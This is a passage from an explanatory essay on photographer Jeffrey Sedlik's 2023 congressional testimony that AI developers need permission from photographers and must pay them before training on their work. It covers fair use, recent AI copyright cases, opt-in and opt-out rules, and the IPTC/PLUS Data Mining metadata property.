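# Jeffrey Sedlik's case for consent, credit and compensation in AI training

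## Who Jeffrey Sedlik is and what he told Congress

Jeffrey Sedlik is an American advertising photographer and the president of the PLUS Coalition, a nonprofit that sets standards for identifying images and stating the rights in them. On May 17, 2023, he told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that developers of generative AI (software that produces new text, pictures or music on request) should have to get photographers' permission and pay them before training on their photographs. Many developers had gathered hundreds of millions of pictures from the web without permission or payment, and argued that copyright law allowed it.

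Artists often sum up what they want from AI companies as "consent, credit, and compensation". The phrase is not Sedlik's, and his case is mostly about consent and compensation.

### Career and the PLUS Coalition

Sedlik had, by his own count, been a professional photographer and filmmaker for 37 years when he testified. He teaches at ArtCenter College of Design in California and is a past president of American Photographic Artists, a trade association. An undated biography from ArtCenter lists Nike, Disney, Sony and *Rolling Stone* among his clients.

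Sedlik makes his living by licensing his photographs. A photographer who licenses a picture keeps the copyright and sells a client permission to use the picture in a stated way, for example in one magazine or in a year's advertising. The photographer can then license the same picture to other clients. But anyone can copy a digital picture for free. In *Testimony of Jeffrey Sedlik* (2020), Sedlik told a Senate subcommittee that he spent his days and nights searching for unlicensed copies online and sending takedown notices, but the same pictures would reappear, often the same day. He added that most visual artists run tiny businesses, often with no employees. In 2023 he had no statistics on photographers' pay to offer Congress, but he said many make as little as $20,000 to $40,000 a year.

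PLUS works on a related problem, which is that pictures on the web often appear without their owners' names. According to IPTC and PLUS's *A Proposal for Communicating Data Mining Rights from Copyright Holders* (2025), the coalition dates from 2004 and its License Data Format, a machine-readable scheme for stating image rights, dates from 2006. IPTC is a standards body for the press, and photographers and agencies use its metadata scheme to embed captions, credits and terms of use in image files. The PLUS Coalition also publishes a glossary of licensing terms and a standard list of media types, and it is building a registry where the public can look up artists and, eventually, their works.

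Some of this is in wide use. The PLUS Coalition reports that when a photographer fills in the PLUS field for a licensing address, Google Images marks the picture as licensable and sends viewers to that address. At the time of the hearing, PLUS and IPTC were extending their metadata so that artists could state which AI uses they permit or prohibit. That work led to the Data Mining property.

In 2021 Sedlik sued the tattoo artist Katherine von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, who had based a tattoo on his portrait of Miles Davis. According to Mondaq's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, the jury found that the tattoo and a sketch for it were not substantially similar to the photograph, and that four social media posts were fair use. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in January 2026. On June 9 the court vacated that ruling and agreed to rehear the case before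 a larger panel of judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026).

At the rehearing, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to drop one of the circuit's tests of similarity, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. Under that test, jurors decide whether an ordinary observer would find two works alike in their "total concept and feel", in the words of IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026). So the tattoo case has depended largely on how closely a finished work resembles a photograph. His argument about AI doesn't depend on resemblance, because it places the infringement earlier, when a developer makes the copy.

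### The hearing of May 17, 2023

The House subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and the internet wanted to know whether existing copyright law could handle generative AI. Five witnesses testified under oath, and they split three to two on training, according to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023).

Sy Damle, a copyright lawyer at Latham & Watkins and a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, defended it. He said that training would generally count as fair use and that courts could deal with any models that exceeded it. He opposed any general licensing scheme, partly because a model needs billions of works, far more than any earlier American scheme had covered. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed that training is fair use, but he thought the outputs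 could infringe and wanted artists to have a way to exclude their work from training data.

Three people who sell creative work were on the other side. Ashley Irwin, a composer and president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, wanted licenses for everything that goes into a model. Dan Navarro, a songwriter and voice actor, wanted the same but through free negotiation. He rejected compulsory licenses, which owners cannot refuse and whose terms the law sets. Sedlik was the third of the group and spoke last.

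IPWatchdog's *Artists Tell House IP Subcommittee in AI Hearing*, a trade press report from the same day, said all three artists would accept training if they were compensated. This slightly oversimplifies, because Navarro said he kept the right to refuse if he and a company could not agree on terms. Representative Nathaniel Moran suggested to him that credit and compensation without consent amount to just a compulsory license, and Navarro said yes. A compulsory license could satisfy someone who wants only a fair fee, but not someone who also wants the right to refuse.

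### How developers train on pictures, and the law that applies

To build an image generator, a developer first runs a program that crawls the web and collects pictures and the text around them. Callison-Burch said developers collect hundreds of millions of images per model, and that much or even most of the training data for generative AI is under copyright. The developer has to download these pictures, which means copying them.

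The next step is training, commonly by a method called diffusion. Software adds random speckle to a picture, and the model predicts what was added, using the caption as a clue. The software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. After a very large number of rounds, the model can start from pure speckle and a written prompt and remove the speckle step by step until a new picture remains. The finished model is a file of these parameters rather than a collection of photographs.

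Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives copyright owners several exclusive rights, including the right to make copies, called the reproduction right. Distribution, public display and adaptation are separate rights, so a person can infringe by copying a photograph even if nobody else sees the copy. Copyright covers the expression in a work, but not facts, ideas or an artist's style.

Fair use, in Section 107, is the main exception that matters here. A court weighs four factors:

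1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the user took, and whether that part was the heart of it.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

No single factor decides every fair use case, and results depend heavily on the facts. Damle reminded the subcommittee that the Supreme Court found home recording on VCRs to be fair use in 1984, while the music-sharing service Napster later lost. Sedlik said that a teacher who wants a picture for a lesson on B.B. King needs a license for Sedlik's portrait of him, but that using the portrait in a lesson about the portrait itself would be fair use.

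The fair use factors are easy to misapply. Representative Deborah Ross argued that human works are the heart of AI and treated this as a point under the third factor, but that factor concerns how much a user took from the original work, not how much the new product depends on human work in general.

Lawyers usually treat fair use as an affirmative defense. Once the photographer shows that he owns the picture and that the developer copied it, the developer has the burden of proving that the copying was fair. Sedlik emphasized this point, telling Congress that fair use is a defense and "not a right". But that burden doesn't make fair use a lesser kind of permission, because under Section 107 a fair use is not an infringement.

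### The argument in five steps

Sedlik made his case in a short speech, in answers to questions and in a written statement, which American Photographic Artists published as *Jeff Sedlik Testifies in AI Hearing on APA's Behalf*. He did not number his premises. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Ingestion makes copies. Ingestion is Sedlik's word for copying works into the data from which developers train a model. He reported finding thousands of unlicensed copies of his photographs in databases that AI systems use, though he named neither the databases nor his method of searching. Little hangs on his count, because the other side granted the point. Representative Ted Lieu asked Damle whether training on Taylor Swift's songs means downloading them, and Damle said it does.

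2. Copying needs the owner's permission unless a court finds fair use. Developers say their generated pictures are not substantially similar to the originals. Sedlik's reply is that the reproduction right stands alone, so the copy made for training can infringe whatever comes out at the other end.

3. Owners already sell licenses for this use. Photographers have long sold artist reference licenses, which let an artist use a photograph as a visual reference for a new work, and Sedlik put ingestion in the same category. Stock photo agencies, he said, now routinely sell licenses for AI training. He had offered his own pictures for training for years, but he did not say whether anyone had bought.

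4. Unlicensed ingestion takes that market. A developer who can scrape a picture for free has little reason to pay for it.

5. So developers must get permission in advance, and pay. The money could go straight to the artist, through an agent, or through a collective license, which covers many owners' works at once. For collective licensing he named the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing. ArtCenter's biography lists Sedlik as a director of that society, and he had testified on its behalf in 2020.

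The first two steps make out a claim of infringement and leave the developer to prove fair use. The third and fourth steps are meant to defeat that defense. Sedlik never named the fourth fair use factor, but it covers harms like a lost market for licenses.

Sedlik stated the second premise more strongly in his written statement than in his answer to Representative Zoe Lofgren. He wrote that making copies for AI "is copyright infringement, on a massive scale", but he told Lofgren that copying is infringement "unless, fact-specifically, it's fair use". Only the milder version fits his view that courts must decide fair use case by case.

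The fourth premise concerns only the market for training licenses. Sedlik did complain that photographers have to compete with "machine-made derivatives" of their own works, but he told Lofgren that most photographers were not "whining" about AI making pictures easier to create. He said they objected to the use of their work without permission or pay.

It is also unclear whether the last step describes the law or asks for a new one. If the premises hold, developers already need permission, and Congress need only leave the law alone. If courts find training to be fair use, "must" becomes a request for legislation. Representative Ben Cline asked Navarro whether he would want the law changed in that event, and Navarro said he wasn't qualified to answer. No one asked Sedlik the same question. *Statement of Ashley Irwin* (2023) proposed a new Section 123 of the Copyright Act that would make it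 an infringement to use human works for training without prior written permission. Sedlik's written statement contains no comparable proposal. Two years later, IPTC and PLUS jointly took the position that existing copyright law is enough for licensing to AI platforms.

Callison-Burch raised a possibility that would limit the argument. A developer could have an existing model write a trillion words, throw that model away and train a new one on the text, which nobody would own. Ingesting that text would copy no copyrighted work, so the first premise would not apply, although the discarded model would still have learned from human work. He called this an armchair experiment, and he was talking about text rather than photographs.

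### Where "consent, credit, and compensation" comes from

At this hearing the formula came from Irwin, who told the subcommittee that AI companies should keep to the "Three Cs": consent by creators to the use of their works, credit wherever their works are used, and compensation at fair market rates for both ingestion and the output that follows. He gave no source for the phrase, so he may well have picked it up elsewhere. Navarro used a variant, "Permission, credit compensation", when he imagined using AI to recreate the voice of his late musical partner. Two members of the subcommittee then repeated Irwin's version in their questions. Two months later the phrase reached the Senate in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), in which the artist accused AI companies of using artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation".

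Sedlik's written statement asks for permission and payment but not credit. He came closest to asking for credit at the end of the hearing, when Navarro finished an answer by naming consent, credit and compensation, and Sedlik, speaking next, began by agreeing with his colleagues.

His work on credit is mostly on image identification. He told Cline that social media platforms strip embedded metadata from pictures, and he asked Congress to make removing it illegal even when the person who does so doesn't intend to help anyone infringe. Developers can use this metadata to identify a photograph's owner. Irwin's "credit wherever" would go further by requiring developers to name the people whose work a system has used, which is much harder when a model was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

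Late in the session Representative Madeleine Dean asked whether any company was "doing it right". Irwin and Navarro knew of none. Sedlik was slightly more hopeful. He said some platforms were starting to adapt their systems to respect authors' rights, "or at least they are saying that this is in progress". He then named two "gateways" that worried him: the database, where a developer decides which pictures go into training, and the prompt box, where a user can upload somebody else's photograph and ask for a new picture based on it. His five-step argument concerns the database. A developer who had licensed every training picture would still have to deal with copies that users upload through the prompt box.

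## Permission: does copying a photograph for training infringe?

Courts have long accepted the core of Sedlik's claim that a copy made for training can infringe regardless of what the model later produces. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the game company Accolade copied Sega's programs to find out how to make games that ran on Sega's console. Accolade argued that copies made along the way could not infringe unless the finished games did. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument but held that the copying was fair use, because Accolade had no other way to get at the unprotected parts of the programs.

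The reproduction right is separate from a copyright owner's other rights, but it is still subject to fair use. Section 106 of the Copyright Act, which grants these rights, begins "Subject to sections 107 through 122", and section 107 is the fair use provision.

### Facts and expression

Damle and Callison-Burch said the copying was fair because a model takes only facts and patterns from the works. Sedlik answered this point when Representative Lofgren asked about paying creators. He said that images are data, "but they're not merely unprotected facts", and that a photograph is his depiction of a fact, made with his own creative expression.

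Copyright doesn't cover facts, however much work went into collecting them. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from another company's phone book, because facts have no author. Anyone may likewise learn what B.B. King looked like from Sedlik's portrait of him. But the lighting, framing and moment that Sedlik chose are expression, and the Supreme Court has protected such choices since an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A developer who downloads a photograph for the facts in it also copies this expression.

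Damle accepted this, telling Representative Kevin Kiley that photocopying library books to write an essay on Lincoln would infringe without a fair use defense. But he called it "quintessential fair use" if the writer wanted only the facts and the essay didn't infringe the books. He drew on the Google Books case, in which a court ruled in 2015 that Google could scan millions of books without permission, mainly because users could search the books but read only snippets. Callison-Burch, in *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright*, called copying for training "non-expressive" in the same way.

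Damle's photocopying example is weaker than he made it sound. Five days after the hearing, Baumgarten (2023), another former general counsel of the Copyright Office, wrote to the subcommittee that he "could not disagree more" with such a categorical view. He wrote that people in the 1960s were just as certain that photocopying was fair use, and that they made similar arguments: everyone did it, asking thousands of authors was impossible, and the country would fall behind. Courts later ruled against them in several leading cases.

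Baumgarten had represented the publishers in those cases. One of them, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), is close to Damle's example. A Texaco scientist had photocopied eight journal articles to keep for reference, and the Second Circuit held that this was not fair use, partly because publishers already had a way to license such copies. The scientist presumably wanted the articles for their facts, and he didn't publish a competing article, so copying in order to learn can infringe.

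Developers probably also want more than facts from photographs. In his written statement, published by American Photographic Artists as *Jeff Sedlik Testifies at Congressional Hearing* (2023), Sedlik wrote that they use professional pictures "because of their significant expressive value". This is plausible, because a casual snapshot can show a model what a guitar looks like but is less useful for showing how a professional would light one.

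Still, copyright protects the particular combination of choices in a picture, not a way of lighting guitars. A developer can therefore admit that its model learns photographic craft but deny that it takes anything protected.

That denial fails when a model memorizes a picture and can reproduce it. Callison-Burch called this rare and cited a review that put the risk at 0.03% of a sample of images. The figure matches the result of a 2023 experiment by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in its training data and recovered about 100 of them. Most photographs are duplicated less often, so their rate is probably lower, but the experiment shows that a model can retain expression.

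### The young singer

Callison-Burch also compared training to human learning. He told Representative Lieu that a teenager can learn to sing from Taylor Swift's songs, and that the question of infringement comes up only when the teenager releases an album.

Representative Lance Gooden replied that he was "not real worried about a middle school child taking over the music industry". His point is about harm and doesn't settle whether learning from a work requires permission.

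The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, asked who pays for the material used in training. He said students usually pay for their textbooks once and owe nothing more for what they learn from them. Damle said machines need billions of works because they learn less efficiently than people. Issa answered that being "a bad student" was no reason not to pay. Irwin added that musicians who inspired later ones had earned royalties from radio play, records and sheet music. Damle called payment "a different question". Callison-Burch said his students learn from free web pages, but he agreed that it matters where developers get their material.

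Issa's point helps Sedlik less than it may seem, because a student who buys a textbook pays for a copy, not for permission to learn from it. By the same logic, a developer could buy one copy of each book and train on it without asking the author. Many photographs are also on web pages that anyone can view for free.

In his own answer, Sedlik distinguished influence from copying. Issa had shown the witnesses a group portrait of presidents by the painter Andy Thomas, who had worked from photographs. Sedlik said there might be no infringement if Thomas had drawn inspiration from several photographs of each man, but there might be if he had traced one on a light box or projected it onto the canvas.

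This is sensible, but it depends on how much of a photograph ends up in the painting, so it fits poorly with the standalone argument. If every copy counts, Thomas might have infringed just by saving the photographs to his computer, however original the painting. Sedlik did not take his argument that far. His B.B. King example has a related problem, because the teacher who needs a license is showing the portrait to a class, whereas a developer may never show it to anyone.

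A better reply to Callison-Burch is that the singer makes no copies. Section 106 gives owners no right over private listening, and a memory isn't a copy in the legal sense. If she downloaded every song from a pirate site, the record company could sue her for the downloads even if she never sang. The comparison leaves out the download, the step Sedlik objects to, but it can still help a court decide whether the download was fair use.

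### "Not a right"

Sedlik's statement that fair use is "not a right" is half correct. The Supreme Court called fair use an affirmative defense in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). But under Section 107 a fair use is not an infringement, and Section 108, which covers libraries, refers to "the right of fair use".

Some judges have taken this wording seriously. Judge Stanley Birch of the Eleventh Circuit wrote in 1996, speaking only for himself, that fair use is better viewed as a right. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), which concerned a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that the law authorizes fair use rather than excusing it. Copyright owners, including Sedlik, must therefore consider fair use before they send a takedown notice.

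The label makes little difference at trial, because the developer must prove fair use either way. It matters more to the claim that developers must ask first, because a developer whose use is fair never needed permission. The developer may not know for certain that its use is fair, however, until a court rules.

Sedlik's other point, that courts must decide fair use case by case, is correct and applies to both sides. Baumgarten used it against Damle. It also counts against a sentence in IPTC and PLUS's 2025 submission to the US government, *Response to NITRD NCO Request for Information*: "A 'fair use' provision does not cover commercial AI training." Sedlik may not have written that sentence, since the two organizations wrote the submission on behalf of their members and it lists him as one of five contacts. But the sentence is hard to reconcile with what he told Congress two years earlier.

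The word "commercial" doesn't remove the conflict, because the Supreme Court refused in *Campbell* to presume that commercial uses are unfair, and Google Books was a commercial project. The sentence was too strong as a description of the law in 2025, though it makes sense as a prediction of how courts would rule or as a negotiating position.

### What the open datasets hold

Sedlik never named the "open data bases" where he found his photographs, but the best-known ones at the time came from LAION, a German nonprofit. Stability AI used LAION data to train Stable Diffusion.

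LAION publishes lists that give each picture's web address, caption and a few details such as its size, but not the picture itself. Callison-Burch described one of the datasets, LAION-400M, as ten terabytes of small images with captions and metadata. LAION did assemble such a version, but kept it for internal use and told other people to download the pictures themselves.

Several people therefore make copies at different times:

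- LAION downloads each picture to check that the caption fits. In 2024 a Hamburg court treated such a download as a copy, in a suit by the photographer Robert Kneschke, but found that a German exception for research allowed it.
- A developer downloads the pictures from the listed addresses, then resizes them and loads them into computer memory for training.
- The trained model may itself count as a copy if it has memorized a picture. Courts are still arguing about this.

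Callison-Burch mentioned a website, "Have I been trained?", where artists can search for their work in these datasets. A photographer who finds a picture there has found only a listing for it. If Sedlik searched this way, the thousands of copies of his work were probably on other people's websites. Some of the site owners may have stolen the pictures, while others may be clients who had paid to display them but not to let anyone train on them. A popular photograph can also appear many times.

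A developer who downloaded everything on such a list would almost certainly have copied some of Sedlik's work. His search would give him good reason to ask for that developer's records, though it doesn't prove that any particular developer copied his work.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, became the first American judge to decide whether training a generative model is fair use. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books. Alsup grouped the copies by what Anthropic had done with them.

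Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic had used the books for a very different purpose from the original one. He wrote that the authors' complaint was like objecting to schoolchildren learning to write well, which is close to Callison-Burch's comparison. Anthropic had also bought print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and he found that this was fair use too.

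But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use. He doubted that later training could ever excuse such downloads when a company could have bought the books, and called this kind of piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing".

This supports Sedlik's claim that a copy can infringe regardless of what the outputs look like. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, yet Anthropic still faced a trial over its library. But Alsup rejected the conclusion Sedlik draws, ruling that a company that had bought a book did not need the author's permission to train on it.

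Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, which *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) called a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure. The court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book for the pirated copies, not for training. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in it.

It is unclear how his reasoning would apply to photographs, because a developer who copies a picture from a public web page hasn't bought it and usually hasn't taken it from a pirate library either. The photographer may have posted it for people to look at, or somebody else may have posted it illegally, and a program that crawls the web can't easily tell which. I expect developers to argue that viewing and downloading were both free, and photographers to answer that letting people look at a picture doesn't license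 them to copy it.

Other courts don't have to follow Alsup. Two days after his ruling, another judge in the same court, ruling for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". That July, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the issue was still a "novel question of law". In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling against the legal research company Ross, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

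Copyright owners still contest the point. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade group, argued that training is not transformative and that OpenAI was wrong to rely on *Bartz*. It relied instead on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided the day after Sedlik testified. In that case a photographer defeated the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's version of her portrait of Prince to a magazine. The Court gave weight to the fact that both pictures served much the same purpose, as magazine portraits of Prince.

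### The image cases

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the oldest American class action over image generators. Three artists, including Karla Ortiz, filed it in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims go ahead. The artists go further than Sedlik by arguing that the model itself contains copies of their work. Orrick found this theory plausible enough to proceed but has not decided whether it is true.

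Judge Orrick will not decide soon whether the training was fair use. The hearing on that question, and on whether the case can proceed as a class action, is now set for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). There is no trial date. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant any more delays.

A newer case is closer to Sedlik's situation. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, says that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of them for training without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. In October 2026 the three companies asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that their outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability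 AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Even if the argument about outputs succeeds, the companies still have to justify the copies they made for training.

Getty Images, the stock photo agency, sued Stability AI in both Britain and the United States. It dropped its claim about training at the London trial in 2025 because it could not show that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy Stability AI had brought into Britain. The High Court disagreed because the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

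The High Court therefore never ruled on whether the copying for training was lawful. Its decision also shows a practical weakness in Sedlik's argument. Copyright law is national, so a photographer who objects to the copying has to sue under the law of the country where the developer copied the photograph.

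## Opt-in, opt-out and credit

Representative Ross asked the three artists whether they would license their work for AI training on reasonable terms. All three were willing, but Sedlik added, "This can't be an opt-out and shouldn't require an opt-in."

An opt-out rule lets a developer train on a work unless its owner has objected, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. Taken literally, Sedlik rejected both. But he had just said that copyright protection is automatic, so he probably meant that photographers shouldn't have to do anything to be protected. On that reading, a photographer's silence counts as refusal. The "advance permission" he called for in his written statement amounts to an opt-in rule.

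A photographer's silence counts as refusal only if training requires permission. If training is fair use, even an explicit refusal has no legal force, so an opt-out law would give photographers a new right to refuse. If training infringes, the same law would weaken the right they already have, because they would have to object to keep their work out.

### What IPTC and PLUS asked for

In 2025 IPTC and PLUS made nearly identical submissions to the British and American governments, both recommending opt-in. Britain had asked the public to choose among several policies, and IPTC and PLUS's *A Proposal for Communicating Data Mining Rights* favored "Option 1", which would require licensing in all cases. The two organizations opposed relying on "Option 3", a broad exception for data mining (automated analysis of large collections of works) that owners could opt out of.

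This mostly agrees with what Sedlik told Congress, since an opt-in rule also protects an owner who does nothing. The clearest difference is that Sedlik wanted developers to pay, while neither submission discusses payment. Both suggest that metadata, together with other technical signals, "could take the place of a formal licence agreement". A photographer who marks a picture as open to training gives permission without setting a price.

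### The case against opt-out

Website owners usually object to crawlers through robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not visit. IPTC and PLUS argue that this is a poor tool for photographers.

They first complain that robots.txt works by site or directory, while rights vary from picture to picture. This is slightly overstated, because a site owner can list a single file's address. But a newspaper with a million pictures would have to keep a million addresses up to date. They also say that robots.txt can't separate one use from another, such as search from generative AI. It can when a company offers separate controls, as Google does for search and for training its Gemini models.

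A bigger problem is that photographers often don't run the sites that show their work. As IPTC and PLUS put it, much of what publishers display "is not theirs to give". A newspaper, for example, may have licensed a picture for one article. Only the newspaper can edit its robots.txt, but letting AI crawlers in doesn't give it the right to license the picture for training.

They also object that site owners have to block each AI crawler by name, so a new one can copy the whole site before anybody notices it. Owners can avoid this by blocking every crawler except those they list, but then their site may disappear from search engines and archives they forgot to include.

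Embedded metadata avoids some of these problems because it is part of the picture file. But many social platforms and publishing systems remove it, often by accident or because their operators believe smaller files will make a site faster. IPTC and PLUS told the American government that they had campaigned against this for more than ten years. They conclude that developers cannot infer what a picture's owner wants from the absence of an objection.

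I find this the most convincing part of their case, because stripping does much less damage under an opt-in rule. If a platform strips a photographer's "yes" from a picture, the developer leaves the picture out and she may lose a sale. Under an opt-out rule, the developer can use the picture against her wishes if a platform strips her "no".

Opt-in also has a weakness because anyone can write "allowed" into a file. Neither submission explains how a developer would check that the person who did so owned the picture.

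### The Data Mining property

PLUS developed the Data Mining property with IPTC and published it in September 2023, four months after Sedlik testified. IPTC adopted it in October. Sedlik and four co-authors wrote about it in *The "Data Mining" Embedded Image/Video Metadata Property* (Quinn, Steidl and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a workshop on controlling AI crawlers.

The property is a single field that takes a value from a fixed list. The main values are:

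- unspecified
- allowed
- prohibited
- prohibited except for search engine indexing
- prohibited for AI or machine learning training
- prohibited for generative AI training

A few other values combine a prohibition with a pointer to fuller terms, in the same file or on the web. There is no value for "allowed for a fee", so a photographer who wants to sell training licenses has to choose a prohibition and state her terms elsewhere.

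The field sits in a block of labeled text called XMP, which most common image formats can hold. To check it, a crawler downloads the file, finds the XMP block and reads the field. The software can then keep or discard the image automatically.

A crawler has to fetch at least part of an image file before it can read an opt-out stored inside it. On a strict reading of Sedlik's first premise, the developer has made a copy by then. A crawler can read robots.txt before it downloads any pictures, so photographers have some reason to want both kinds of opt-out.

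### One photograph on the web

Suppose a photographer takes a picture at a concert and adds her name, a licensing address and the value "prohibited for generative AI training" to its metadata. She then licenses the picture to a news site for one article.

The site's software makes smaller versions for phones and laptops. If it strips the metadata, her objection disappears from every copy the public can see, though her original still has it. The site may block AI crawlers through robots.txt, but that is the publisher's decision.

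A reader then posts the picture on a social platform that strips metadata. The new copy has neither her name nor her objection, and the news site's robots.txt doesn't apply there. Posting a screenshot would have the same result even on a platform that preserves metadata, because a screenshot is a new file.

When a scraper finds both copies, it may be able to read her objection in the news site's version, but the social platform's version shows no objection. Even the objection in the news site's version can get lost later, because a list like LAION's doesn't include the Data Mining value. A developer who downloads pictures from the list would have to check the field again before resizing them, since resizing often discards metadata.

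The property therefore works as an opt-out tool only if everyone who handles the picture preserves it and the developer chooses to check for it. It works better as evidence, because a developer who copied the news site's version would find it hard to claim that the owner had given no sign of objecting.

### Whether developers look

There is little public evidence that AI developers obey the property. IPTC and PLUS list software that supports it, including the metadata tool ExifTool and, through plugins, Photoshop, but they name no AI developer that obeys it. They do report that Google, Meta and Apple use another IPTC field, which marks pictures made by AI. This suggests that the obstacle isn't technical. The two organizations want governments to require developers to take embedded metadata into account, which would be unnecessary if developers already did so reliably.

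Developers have sometimes accepted objections made in other ways. Stability AI agreed to leave out of its training data works whose owners had objected through Spawning, the company behind the "Have I been trained?" website. By March 2023 Spawning had gathered objections covering about 80 million pictures, mostly through partner platforms rather than from individual artists. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others signed a European code of practice, promising to follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals. The code lists metadata attached to individual works as an example of such signals, so it could cover the Data Mining property if enough owners use it.

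### Credit and the missing name

A developer must know who a photographer is before it can credit or pay her. Irwin told the subcommittee that every registered piece of music has a work number and every composer an identifying number. Photographs have no identifier that is as widely used, and stripping their metadata often removes the photographer's name as well as her objection to AI training.

Sedlik told Representative Cline that mature technologies could identify pictures. One is image recognition, in which software compares a picture's visible content with pictures whose owners are known. It can work even after a platform has removed all the metadata. Another is steganography, which hides a signal in the image itself.

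Image recognition needs a collection to compare pictures with, and the planned PLUS registry could provide one. In 2023 Sedlik described the registry as still in development, and neither 2025 submission mentions it. Developers probably can't use it yet to clear a large training set.

Representative Issa suggested a simpler form of credit: Congress could require developers to make their training data searchable, so that artists could find out whether their work was included. A searchable index would also help photographers who want to object or sue, but it wouldn't credit anyone for a particular generated picture. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Callison-Burch told Cline that it is "impossible to understand" how much of a system's output is due to Stephen King rather than to somebody posting on Reddit. Metadata can help with credit in the training data, but it doesn't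 show how much each work contributed to an output.

### Section 1202

Sedlik's main legislative request at the hearing was about the stripping of metadata from works. Section 1202 of the Copyright Act protects "copyright management information", which includes the owner's name and the terms for using a work. The Data Mining property probably qualifies because it records such terms.

Sedlik told Cline that removing this information is illegal only when someone does it on purpose to help or hide infringement. The actual test in a civil case is a little easier to meet. The photographer must show that the defendant intentionally removed the information and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that doing so would help or hide infringement.

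It is still hard to prove that a company knew, or had reason to know, that removing metadata would lead to infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two real estate photographers sued a company whose software removed metadata from pictures of houses. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they hadn't shown this knowledge. A social platform that strips metadata from every upload to save space could make a similar defense.

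Sedlik's proposal to drop the link to infringement left open whether removing copyright information from a picture would still have to be intentional to break the law. A rule that required intent wouldn't cover the accidental removal that IPTC and PLUS describe as common. Without that requirement, a local club could break the law by using website software that strips the information when it shrinks members' pictures. Damages under the statute run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so Congress would then need to reduce them or exempt innocent mistakes.

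A narrower law could require large platforms to preserve the owner's name, licensing address and Data Mining value. Either change would keep this information in the file, but Congress would need a separate rule to make developers read it.

### The case for opt-out

Callison-Burch presented the opt-out he favored as an ethical matter for the industry. He believes training is fair use, so the opt-out would give artists more control than he thinks the law does.

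The main argument for opt-out is that developers can't ask every copyright owner for permission. Copyright covers casual snapshots as well as professional work, and in the United States it generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Many pictures online have no name attached, and some of their owners have died or forgotten posting them. Under a strict opt-in rule, a developer couldn't use those pictures at any price, even if the owners wouldn't have minded.

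In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) calls the European opt-out balanced because developers don't have to license every work and owners can still object. He adds that copyright would still apply to a model's outputs. But that doesn't address Sedlik's complaint about copying works to train models.

Biga also accepts that an opt-out works only with clear criteria and standardized, machine-readable objections. IPTC and PLUS would agree about the standards, but they say that metadata stripping currently prevents those standards from working.

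They answer the problem of scale by suggesting that software could search for pictures marked "allowed", so a developer wouldn't have to negotiate billions of contracts. This would work for photographers who use the field, but nearly all older pictures and family snapshots would stay unavailable. So opt-in is workable in the sense that a developer can leave out whatever it can't clear. The main disagreement is over whether enough pictures would remain to train a good model, and who should bear the loss if they don't.

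### The European opt-out and *Kneschke v. LAION*

The European Union chose opt-out in 2019, before image generators were widely available. Article 4 of its copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A separate exception for research organizations has no opt-out. The EU's later AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

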